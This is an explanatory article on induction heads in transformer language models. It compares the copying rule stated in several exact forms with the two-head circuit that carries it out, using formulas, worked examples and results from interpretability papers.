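# Induction heads: comparing a copying rule with the circuit that carries it out

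## Attention heads and two ways to explain what a model does

An induction head is a small component of a language model that helps the model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* mentions "Mr. Dursley", and when the text a little later reads "Mrs. Durs", the model gives a high probability to "ley" as the next piece of text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named these components in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and illustrated them with the first paragraph of that book.

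One way to explain that "ley" is with a rule: when something has already occurred in a text and its first part comes up again, the model gives the same continuation a higher probability. Another is to trace which parts of the model raised that probability. Comparing the two explanations takes some knowledge of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models.

### From text to a prediction

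A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps common strings whole and breaks rare ones into pieces. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which becomes five tokens. Tokenizers split text differently, so we will assume for simplicity that "Dursley" becomes "Durs" and "ley".

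At every position in the text the model produces one number for each vocabulary entry, the logit of that entry. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, then

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Raising one logit by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies the odds of that token by about 2.7. During training, the model receives ordinary text and predicts each next token. The loss, or penalty, for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "ley" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Copying can therefore show up as a higher logit for the copied token or as a lower loss on repeated text.

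A model turns tokens into logits through the residual stream, a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still often use, the vector has 768 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions. They alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits.

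Since every layer only adds to the stream, the logits are a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum with one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. So it makes sense to ask how much of the logit for "ley" came directly from a particular head. A head's term leaves out its indirect effect, which comes from changing what later layers compute. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, which complicates the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that for a fixed input this rescaling only reweights the terms, so the sum still holds as an approximation.

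### Inside an attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head takes information from the current position and earlier ones, and adds a mixture of it to the stream at the current position. It cannot draw on later positions, so the model cannot use the token it has to predict.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, each with 64 entries in GPT-2 Small: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query at the current position $i$ and the key at a source position $j$ give a score through their dot product, and a softmax over positions turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

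$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. To attend to a position is to give it a large weight. Suppose that at the second "Durs" the earlier "ley" has a score of 4 and nine other positions have a score of 0. Then "ley" gets about 86% of the attention. The head mixes the values in these proportions, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the mixture back to the width of the stream:

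$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. Elhage and colleagues found that in this case heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing. Because a large weight doesn't always mean a large effect, a plot of attention weights alone can be misleading.

Queries and keys matter only through their product, and the same goes for the value and output matrices. Multiplying them out splits the head in two:

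$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes once it attends there. Nanda uses the names for these matrices, while Elhage and colleagues extend the matrices at both ends so that they map tokens to tokens. The extended OV circuit is $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Each entry gives the effect of attending to one token on an output token's logit. If attending to "ley" raises the logit of "ley", and most other tokens behave likewise, the head copies. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to read in full.

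The content a head writes from a source position depends only on that source, and the current token affects only how much weight the source gets. Elhage and colleagues show how this limits models with a single attention layer. A head that increases the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also increase the probability of "bay" after "keep … in", because it writes the same content from "keep" in both cases.

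### How one head builds on another

A head in the first layer can compare only the tokens themselves and their positions. At "Durs", it can attend to an earlier "ley" if its weights already link those two tokens, but it cannot detect that this "ley" came right after a "Durs". One-layer models still copy a good deal. An eigenvalue test of the heads' OV circuits classified 10 of the 12 heads in one such model as copying heads, but they copied a token only to places where general statistics of the language made it plausible.

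Heads in later layers read a stream that earlier heads have already written to. Two heads compose when the earlier head's output is an important part of what the later head reads. A head has three inputs, so there are three kinds of composition, which Nanda illustrates with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in". In Q-composition, an earlier component has recorded at "in" that a place name should follow, and this shapes the query. In K-composition, an earlier component has recorded at "Tower" that a proper name ends there, and this shapes the key, so that later positions can find it. In V-composition, an earlier component has stored information at "Tower", such as the fact that the tower is in Paris, and the later head carries it to "in".

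Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition changes what it moves, and Elhage and colleagues show that the pair then acts like one combined head, whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of the originals. They measure K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ by

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

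where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. From this they subtract the value expected of random matrices of the same shapes. A high score means that the later head's QK circuit reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. That is a fact about the weights, and whether the model makes use of the connection on a given text is a separate matter. Their original diagram of these scores also contained errors from a software bug, for which they have since published a correction.

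### A rule and a circuit

A rule maps a pattern in the input to a change in the output. In the running example, "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in the text, so when "Durs" appears again, the probability of "ley" rises. The rule leaves out layers, heads and weights. We can test it by giving the model texts and checking the probabilities it outputs. Barez and colleagues call this behavioural interpretability, the study of a model through its inputs and outputs on a finite test set, with the inside treated as a black box. This takes little effort and works just as well on models that are not transformers.

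The Dursley example also shows where the copying rule falls short as an explanation. A model trained on *Harry Potter* might well put "ley" after "Durs" even with no earlier "Dursley" to copy, and the output would look the same. A tester can avoid this problem by using invented names or random tokens, but no choice of inputs reveals which parts of the model produced the output. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models can match on every input and output and still compute the answer in radically different ways.

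A circuit explanation describes the model's internal computation. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and whose edges are the flow of information between them. (The word has a narrower sense in the QK and OV circuits of a single head.) For "ley", the circuit consists of two heads. The earlier head writes information at the position of "ley" that the preceding token was "Durs", and the later head uses that information to attend there and raise the logit of "ley". This circuit yields predictions that the copying rule does not. For example, removing the earlier head should stop the later one from finding that position, even though the text is unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, requires any mechanistic claim to predict what happens when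 someone edits a part of the proposed circuit.

A model can follow the copying rule without having such a pair of heads, and a model that has the pair can still do most of its copying by other means.

Researchers test circuits mainly by ablation and patching. Ablation replaces a component's output, usually with zero or its average, and then runs the rest of the model. If the logit of "ley" falls sharply, the model depended on that component to predict it in this text.

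Patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on a different text. For example, one could run the model on the Dursley passage and on a copy where the earlier name is "Thompson", then use one head's output from the Dursley run in place of its output in the Thompson run. If "ley" regains its high probability, that head's output contained information that changing the name had removed.

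Barez and colleagues cover both operations with one formula:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the text, $S$ the components under test, $\tilde h_S$ the replacement for their outputs, and $M$ the quantity of interest, for instance the logit of "ley". A large drop in $M$ after the replacement suggests that the components are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, one leaves the circuit intact and replaces everything outside it. Circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance, though they cite no measurement for that range. They attribute much of the difficulty to redundant pathways.

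Patching also requires assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists three: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric captures the property the researcher cares about.

### Where the subject came from

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of transformers with no MLPs and at most two attention layers. They found induction heads in the two-layer models but never in the one-layer ones. In the two-layer model they analyzed in detail, most heads did not compose significantly with any other. The exceptions were one first-layer head and the few second-layer heads that read from it. These second-layer heads were the induction heads.

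Much the same group published a follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), in March 2022. They analysed 34 transformers of many sizes over the course of training and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in loss as a model has more preceding text to go on. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones.

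Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in large models by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They dropped the weights as a criterion because MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse. Since then the term has had two definitions, a mechanistic one from the two-layer models and a behavioural one, which are not guaranteed to cover the same heads.

Induction heads suit a comparison of rule and circuit unusually well. The rule fits on one line, and Elhage and colleagues traced the mechanism in the two-layer model to particular weight matrices. Nanda counts the circuit among the best understood in language models and notes that it runs from the input to the output, whereas a curve-detecting circuit in an image model ends at a neuron partway through. Because the induction rule and circuit both start from tokens and end at logits, one can check both against the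 same logits. The comparison is less secure in large models. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues expected their attention-only methods to explain only a small portion of such a model, although they reported finding many induction heads in large models, produced by the same kind of composition.

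## The copying rule stated exactly

The rule "After [A][B]…[A], predict [B]" is hard to test because it leaves several things unspecified. If A has occurred several times with a different token after it each time, any of those tokens could be B. The rule doesn't state how much B's probability should increase, so a rise from 1% to 2% fits it as well as a rise from 1% to 99%. It doesn't cover texts in which A is new. It also doesn't account for what the model learned in training, which may strongly favour some other token. After "United", for example, training may favour "States" even if the last "United" in the text came before "Airlines".

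Olsson and colleagues avoid most of these questions because their behavioural definition requires only that a head make B more likely, by any amount, on repeated random tokens. That is enough to sort heads into groups, but it is too loose to describe what a model outputs, since almost any increase would confirm it.

### Three versions of the rule

Let the text so far be the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, where $x_n$ is the current token, A. The earlier occurrences of A are at the positions

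$$M = \{\, j < n : x_j = x_n \,\}$$

and the token after each of them, $x_{j+1}$, is a follower. The simplest exact version is the latest-match rule, which puts all the probability on the follower of the most recent A:

$$p(t) = 1 \ \text{ if } t = x_{j^*+1}, \qquad j^* = \max M$$

The count rule uses every earlier A and divides the probability in proportion to what came next:

$$p(t) = \frac{|\{\, j \in M : x_{j+1} = t \,\}|}{|M|}$$

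The fixed-boost rule starts from the logits $z_t$ that the model would produce without any copying, and adds the same amount $\delta$ to the logit of each follower:

$$z'_t = \begin{cases} z_t + \delta & \text{if } t \text{ is a follower} \\ z_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take the text "Anna Berg, Anna Berg, Anna Cole, Anna", with each word and each comma as one token. Suppose that without copying the model would give "said" a probability of 80%, "Cole" 10%, "Berg" 5% and everything else 5% together. With $\delta = 2$, the three rules give these probabilities for the next token:

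| Next token | Without copying | Latest match | Counts | Fixed boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg | 5% | 0% | 67% | 19% |
| Cole | 10% | 100% | 33% | 38% |
| said | 80% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| all others | 5% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Each rule gives a different top prediction. If a model's top prediction here is "Berg", neither the latest-match rule nor the fixed boost at this setting predicts it correctly.

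The latest-match and count rules make no prediction when A is new. Even when A has appeared before, they give zero probability to every token that hasn't followed it, so the loss is infinite if one of those tokens comes next. Older language models based on counts had the same problem, and their designers used smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen events, and backoff, which falls back on shorter contexts. Earlier analyses of the two-head circuit assumed that attention goes only to exact matches, which reduces the circuit to plain counting. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that with softer attention a two-layer circuit can carry out something similar to smoothing.

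Transformers can learn to count. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained small attention-only models on sequences that each had their own statistics for runs of three tokens. The models first used the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples, with long plateaus in between.

The fixed-boost rule needs no repair. If A is new, the model's ordinary prediction stands. If A has a follower, the boost multiplies the odds of that token by $e^\delta$, so the gain in probability depends on the starting point. With $\delta = 2$ and a single follower, 0.1% becomes 0.7%, 10% becomes 45% and 50% becomes 88%. One can estimate the boost by running a text with and without the earlier pair and comparing the log odds of B:

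$$\hat\delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{1 - p_{\text{with}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}}{1 - p_{\text{without}}}$$

A rise from 1% to 50% gives an estimate of 4.6. If the rule were exactly true, the estimate would be the same for every A, B and text length.

A single attention head can at best approximate a constant boost. In the Dursley example, "ley" had a score of 4 against nine positions at 0 and received 86% of the attention. Against 1,000 such positions, the same score would give it only 5%, and the head would write far less of "ley" into the stream. Other heads or later layers might compensate.

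### Why the rule needs variables

All three versions contain variables. A and B stand for any tokens, and the rule requires only that the current token match the earlier one and that the output match the token that followed it. A table without variables would need a separate line for each pair of tokens, which is 2.5 billion lines for a vocabulary of 50,000. For example, one line would make "ley" more likely if "Durs ley" occurred earlier and the current token is "Durs".

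The main objection to the table, more than its size, is that a model could learn its lines only from pairs it met in training, and most of the 2.5 billion pairs are nonsense that nobody has ever written. If a text contains "cheese Tuesday" and later "cheese" again, the copying rule favours "Tuesday", while a table has a line for this only if the pair came up in training. Olsson and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that induction heads carry out an algorithm that works whatever A and B are, rather than storing a fixed table of statistics. They conclude that the heads can in some sense work on text unlike the training data, as long as the patterns early in a text are a fair guide to the later ones.

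Tables of training statistics nevertheless often match a transformer's top predictions on ordinary text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-Gram Statistics*, Nguyen built rules from how often short runs of tokens occur in the training data, and compared their predictions with those of transformers. The top predictions agreed in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% on Wikipedia.

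On ordinary text, as with "Dursley", a correct prediction often fits both the copying rule and a table of training statistics. The rule and the table give different predictions only where the text departs from the training data, as in "cheese Tuesday".

### Rules extracted from attention features

So far, a person has guessed the rule and then checked it. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead extracted rules automatically from the weights of GPT-2 Small.

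Friedman and colleagues began with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and ideally each has one recognisable meaning, such as "the text mentions a vehicle". The researchers trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on each head's output, and used an existing one with 24,576 features for the residual stream that the heads read.

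A head connects these features through its two circuits. Let $f_q$ be a feature at the current position, $f_k$ a feature at an earlier position and $u$ a feature of the head's output. Two numbers then describe how they interact:

$$\text{attention score} = f_q^\top W_{QK}\, f_k, \qquad \text{value score} = u^\top W_V\, f_k$$

If both are high, the head tends to attend from $q$ back to $k$, and the information it moves from there activates $u$. Friedman and colleagues write this as a skip-gram rule, [k] … [q] → u, where the dots stand for any text in between. One of their examples is a first-layer feature that is active when "If" occurred earlier and the current word is "then".

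The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs for each output feature. The researchers kept the 100 earlier-position features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 current-position features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by a gradient, which estimates how much each pair matters on a small set of texts. They predicted that the output feature is active whenever any of the top pairs is present.

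About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe a majority of the features well. This is encouraging, but 100 rules is a long description of one feature. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a test seldom includes near misses, which are texts that resemble the positive examples but leave the feature inactive.

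Some features needed another kind of rule. One first-layer feature is active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" is in the text. The word "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and contributes nothing to the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and call the word that suppresses the feature a distractor. When they inserted distractors into texts that had activated first-layer features, the activation fell, and each extra copy lowered it further.

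The paper is less clear about how common distractors are. The abstract reports absence rules for over a fourth of first-layer features, the introduction reports them for over a third of skip-gram features, and the results section reports a distractor for most of them. The researchers also isolated a few counting rules, such as one for a feature whose activation tends to grow with the number of times "games" has appeared.

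None of these rules is the copying rule. Friedman and colleagues mention induction heads only as an example of how features combine across layers, which they leave to future work. Their format doesn't suit induction because a skip-gram rule names particular features. "Attend from 'Durs' to the token after an earlier 'Durs'" and the same statement for "Thompson" would be separate rules, and a single rule covering both would need a variable.

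Friedman and colleagues found that the rules fit later layers less well and that features there needed more rules. Induction heads may be part of the reason, since they depend on the output of earlier heads. The researchers suggest a different possible cause, the limitations of the features, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### One layer is already more than a list of rules

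Absence rules are also relevant to an older description of one-layer attention models. Elhage and colleagues described these models in terms of skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together raise or lower the logit of the next token. Read literally, this description treats such a model as a long list of skip-trigrams whose effects add up.

A small example shows why that fails. Suppose a language has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. No single earlier letter helps, because T and F are equally likely after each of A, B, C and D.

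Now let $s(X)$ be the amount by which an earlier letter $X$, with Q as the current letter, favours T over F. If the effects simply add up, the two strings that end in T require

$$s(A) + s(C) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad s(B) + s(D) > 0$$

and the two that end in F require

$$s(A) + s(D) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad s(B) + s(C) < 0$$

The first pair of conditions makes the sum of all four terms positive, and the second pair makes it negative. A general preference for T or F after Q would not help, because it contributes equally to both sums.

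Two heads in a single layer can still solve the task. The first head attends to B whenever B is present and writes nothing from it. If there is no B, it attends to C or D, adding 2 in favour of T for C or 2 in favour of F for D. The second head always attends to C or D, adding 1 in favour of F for C or 1 in favour of T for D. After A, the first head outweighs the second, and after B, only the second has any effect, so the output is correct for all four strings. B changes the output by taking the first head's attention away from C and D, just as "twitter" takes attention away in GPT-2 Small.

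Skip-trigrams still seem to be a good description, provided we add that they compete for attention. Similarly, a protein still has an affinity for a binding site when another protein with a higher affinity blocks it. But to predict what such a model will do, we also have to know which tokens occur together, and a list of separate skip-trigrams doesn't include that information.

The same competition affects copying. A head that normally attends to the token after an earlier A may attend elsewhere if another token in the text has a higher score. Any version of the copying rule that mentions only A and B will therefore have exceptions in a real model.

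### The test on repeated random tokens

To measure copying, researchers show the model a sequence of random tokens twice, so that almost nothing except copying helps it predict the next token. In the first half, the model has no basis for its predictions, and guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. In the second half, a model that copies perfectly has a loss near zero.

On such a sequence, Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and to raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

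Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, give an exact recipe for the first condition. They draw $T = 50$ random tokens and repeat them, which makes 100 positions. If we number these from 0, the prefix-matching score of a head is

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=T}^{2T-2} A_{i,\; i-T+1}$$

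where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. At position 50, for example, the current token is the same as at position 0, so the formula takes the attention to position 1. A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention in the right place.

One can write the copying condition as the average amount by which the head's output $h_i$ raises the correct next token above the rest of the vocabulary:

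$$\text{copying} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=T}^{2T-2} \left[ (W_U h_i)_{x_{i+1}} - \frac{1}{V} \sum_{t} (W_U h_i)_t \right]$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size. We subtract the average because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula includes only the head's direct effect on the logits.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) measured prefix matching in eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The top head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

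Below the highest-scoring heads, researchers have to choose a cutoff. Li and colleagues place it at the bend in the curve of sorted scores, but they drop heads that score 0.1 or less and keep every head above 0.3. This gave 24 to 26 induction heads out of 144 in versions of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned for different tasks, and 15 to 61 in Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, depending on the task. A head that scores just above 0.1 is well above chance, but it still puts about 90% of its attention elsewhere. Their procedure also uses only attention, so a head can qualify without raising any logit.

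A high score doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the head, either. Saldaña Ulloa set the output of each model's top head to zero and measured the effect on a copying task. This hurt performance significantly more than removing random heads did in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family, even though GPT-2 Small's top head had scored 0.935.

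Success on random tokens is good evidence that the rule has variables, but it does little to tell its versions apart. Fifty tokens drawn from 50,000 contain a repeat only about 2% of the time, so nearly every token in the second half has exactly one earlier match. The latest-match rule and the count rule then make the same prediction. The fixed-boost rule favours the same token, although it needs a large boost, since a token that starts at 1 in 50,000 must gain 10.8 in its logit to reach 50%. Distinguishing the versions requires sequences like the one about Anna, in which A has several followers.

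The fixed-length version also has a loophole. With $T = 50$, the correct position is always 49 places back, so a head that always attended 49 places back, regardless of the tokens, would get a perfect score. Varying the sequence length prevents this.

### The rule as a predictor on its own

One can also remove the neural network and measure how well the copying rule predicts text by itself. Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, as part of building a language model that people can inspect.

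Their exact-matching predictor takes the end of the text and looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurred earlier, within a limit of 1,024 tokens. It then counts what followed each match. This is the count rule with a longer A: if $s$ is the longest final run that has an earlier match, and $c$ counts occurrences in the text, then

$$p(t) = \frac{c(s\,t)}{\sum_u c(s\,u)}$$

In their example, a text mentions an "international conference on learning representations", then an "international conference on deep learning", and ends with "international conference on". The predictor gives "learning" and "deep" a probability of one half each, while the latest-match rule would predict "deep".

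Kim and colleagues compared longest-match copying from the current text with Infini-Gram, which applies the same method to a large reference corpus and is in effect an enormous table of training statistics. Their combined model, Induction-Gram, follows whichever source has the longer match, or the current text if the two tie. If the chosen match is no longer than 8 or 9 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, the model switches to approximate matching.

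The measure was the share of cases in which the predictor's top choice was the actual next token. Kim and colleagues did not compute a loss, because count-based predictors so often give a probability of zero. On three collections of text, with the tokenizer of the Llama 2 models, the results were:

| Predictor | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching in the current text | 37.0% | 19.6% | 32.6% |
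| Infini-Gram, 10.3 billion tokens | 20.1% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Infini-Gram, 383 billion tokens | 33.5% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| Induction-Gram, 383 billion tokens | 49.4% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

Exact matching requires no training, yet on BabyLM it beats a table built from 383 billion tokens. On FineWeb, a collection of web text, it gets only half as many tokens right as that table. Which method works better depends on the text, and a fixed boost to the copied token doesn't adjust for this.

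The comparison with GPT-2 is closer. With GPT-2's tokenizer, exact matching was right 36.7% of the time on BabyLM, compared with 46.9% for GPT-2. The figures were 17.2% and 39.0% on FineWeb, and 37.0% and 52.3% on the Pile. Exact matching's accuracy on BabyLM is 78% of GPT-2's, but this doesn't mean that copying accounts for 78% of what GPT-2 does there. Many of the correct tokens are ones a model could also predict from training, such as "the" after "of", and the two predictors may be right on different tokens.

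Long exact matches are rare within 1,024 tokens, and the predictor used short ones in most cases. Approximate matching did better when the exact match was shorter than three tokens. Across all the text, approximate matching raised accuracy by 1.5 to 8.7 percentage points.

The rule can also improve a model that has already learned to copy. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gave a transformer built-in heads that match several tokens and copy what followed them. This lowered the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) by 6.7%, which is a reduction of about 0.07 in the loss. The result suggests that ordinary training does not teach transformers of this size, about 340 million parameters, to copy as well as they could.

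## The two-head circuit, step by step

The copying rule defines which token becomes more likely, and the two-head circuit has to find that token in the text. We will follow the circuit through the text C A B D C A, where each letter is one token. B came after the first A, so the rule predicts B after the second.

### Five computations

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the circuit into five computations:

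1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it.
2. That head copies the token it finds there into the residual stream at the current position.
3. A head in the second layer reads its inputs from the right parts of the stream. The query comes from the current token, the key from what the first head wrote, and the value from the token at the source position.
4. The second head gives a high score where query and key stand for the same token.
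5. It copies the value to the output, which raises that token's logit.

The first two computations make up the previous-token head and the other three the induction head. After the first layer, the stream in our example contains two tokens at nearly every position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | D | C | A |
| Copy of the previous token | none | C | A | B | D | C |

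At position 6 the query is A. The keys come from the bottom row, where the only A is at position 3, so the induction head attends there. The value comes from the row above, so the head writes B.

The circuit fails without the third computation. If the keys came from the token row, the head would attend to the two As and predict another A. If the values came from the bottom row, the head would attend to the right position but copy A.

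Singh and colleagues used two-layer attention-only models and a small labelling task to study how a model learns these computations. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. At first the models guessed between the two labels, and then their accuracy rose abruptly from about 50% to 99.99%.

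To find the cause of the jump, Singh and colleagues "clamped" some of the computations, supplying the correct result from the start of training so that the model had to learn only the rest. The loss fell smoothly when the model had only the copying left to learn, and almost as smoothly when it had only the comparison of queries and keys left. When the model had to learn both, the abrupt drop came back, although it took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. The researchers conclude that the previous-token head, the match and the copy each develop gradually and that their interaction produces the jump.

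The copying step mattered more than earlier accounts had assumed. Adding more characters made only the matching step slower to learn, while adding more labels made only the copying step slower to learn.

The trained model had three previous-token heads and several induction heads, with many-to-many connections between them. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the model still reached 98% when that head was the only one in the second layer. "Two-head circuit" therefore refers to two roles, each of which several heads can share.

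### The matching term

We can write the match as a formula. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and let $P$ be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the previous position, the stream after the first layer is $x_i = e_i + P e_{i-1}$. The induction head's score between the current position $i$ and a source position $j$ then has four terms (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$):

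$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} P\, e_{j-1} + (P e_{i-1})^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + (P e_{i-1})^\top W_{QK} P\, e_{j-1}$$

Induction needs the second term, which compares the current token with the token before the source. The other three can make the head attend to the wrong position. For example, the last term compares the token before the current one with the token before the source. In our text C comes before both As, so this term would favour position 2, where the head would copy A. An ideal induction head makes the second term large and keeps the others small.

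Elhage and colleagues write the useful term as

$$\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W, \qquad W = W_E^\top W_{QK} P\, W_E$$

The symbol $\otimes$ separates three operations. On the query side, the identity $\text{Id}$ leaves the current token where it is. On the key side, $A^{h_{-1}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which moves every token one position forward. The matrix $W$ then scores each pair of tokens. If every token scores highest when paired with itself, the induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token.

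### The eigenvalue test

The matrix $W$ and the extended OV circuit $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ are both too large to read entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarise them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises its own logits, which is a form of copying.

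A perfect copying matrix would be a positive multiple of the identity, with only positive eigenvalues. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. One can express the balance as a single score:

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive, and it is close to 0 for a typical random matrix. The calculation takes little compute because a head with 64-entry values gives $M$ at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which one can get from a 64-by-64 matrix.

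In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching matrix $W$ and the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, and they considered whether this made the result circular. A composition score doesn't measure sign, so the matching matrix could have been large with mostly negative eigenvalues, in which case the head would have avoided the matches.

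The test is still only a summary. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is one token's effect on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore mean that tokens raise their own logits on average, with possible exceptions. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV circuit, where each column gives the effect of attending to one token:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

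The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score. Yet attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 2 and lowers the second token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist, and they rely on the eigenvalue test because it agreed with their manual inspection of the weights.

The corrected composition diagram shows a somewhat more complicated circuit than the original. Two of the induction heads also read from a second first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

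### A match with a finite score

So far we have treated a match as something that either happens or doesn't. In the model it is a number that goes through a softmax. Suppose that in C A B D C A the previous-token head copies perfectly, the match at position 3 has a score of $b$, and the other five positions have a score of 0. The last A then attends to B with weight

$$\frac{e^b}{e^b + 5}$$

This is 0.97 at $b = 5$ and 0.60 at $b = 2$. The rest is divided equally among the other positions, including the current one:

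| Source | $b = 5$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| C (position 1) | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| A (position 2) | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| **B (position 3)** | **96.7%** | **59.6%** |
| D (position 4) | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| C (position 5) | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| A (position 6) | 0.7% | 8.1% |

At $b = 2$, C and A each get 16% in total because they occur twice, and D gets 8%. If the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, the head raises the logits of these tokens too.

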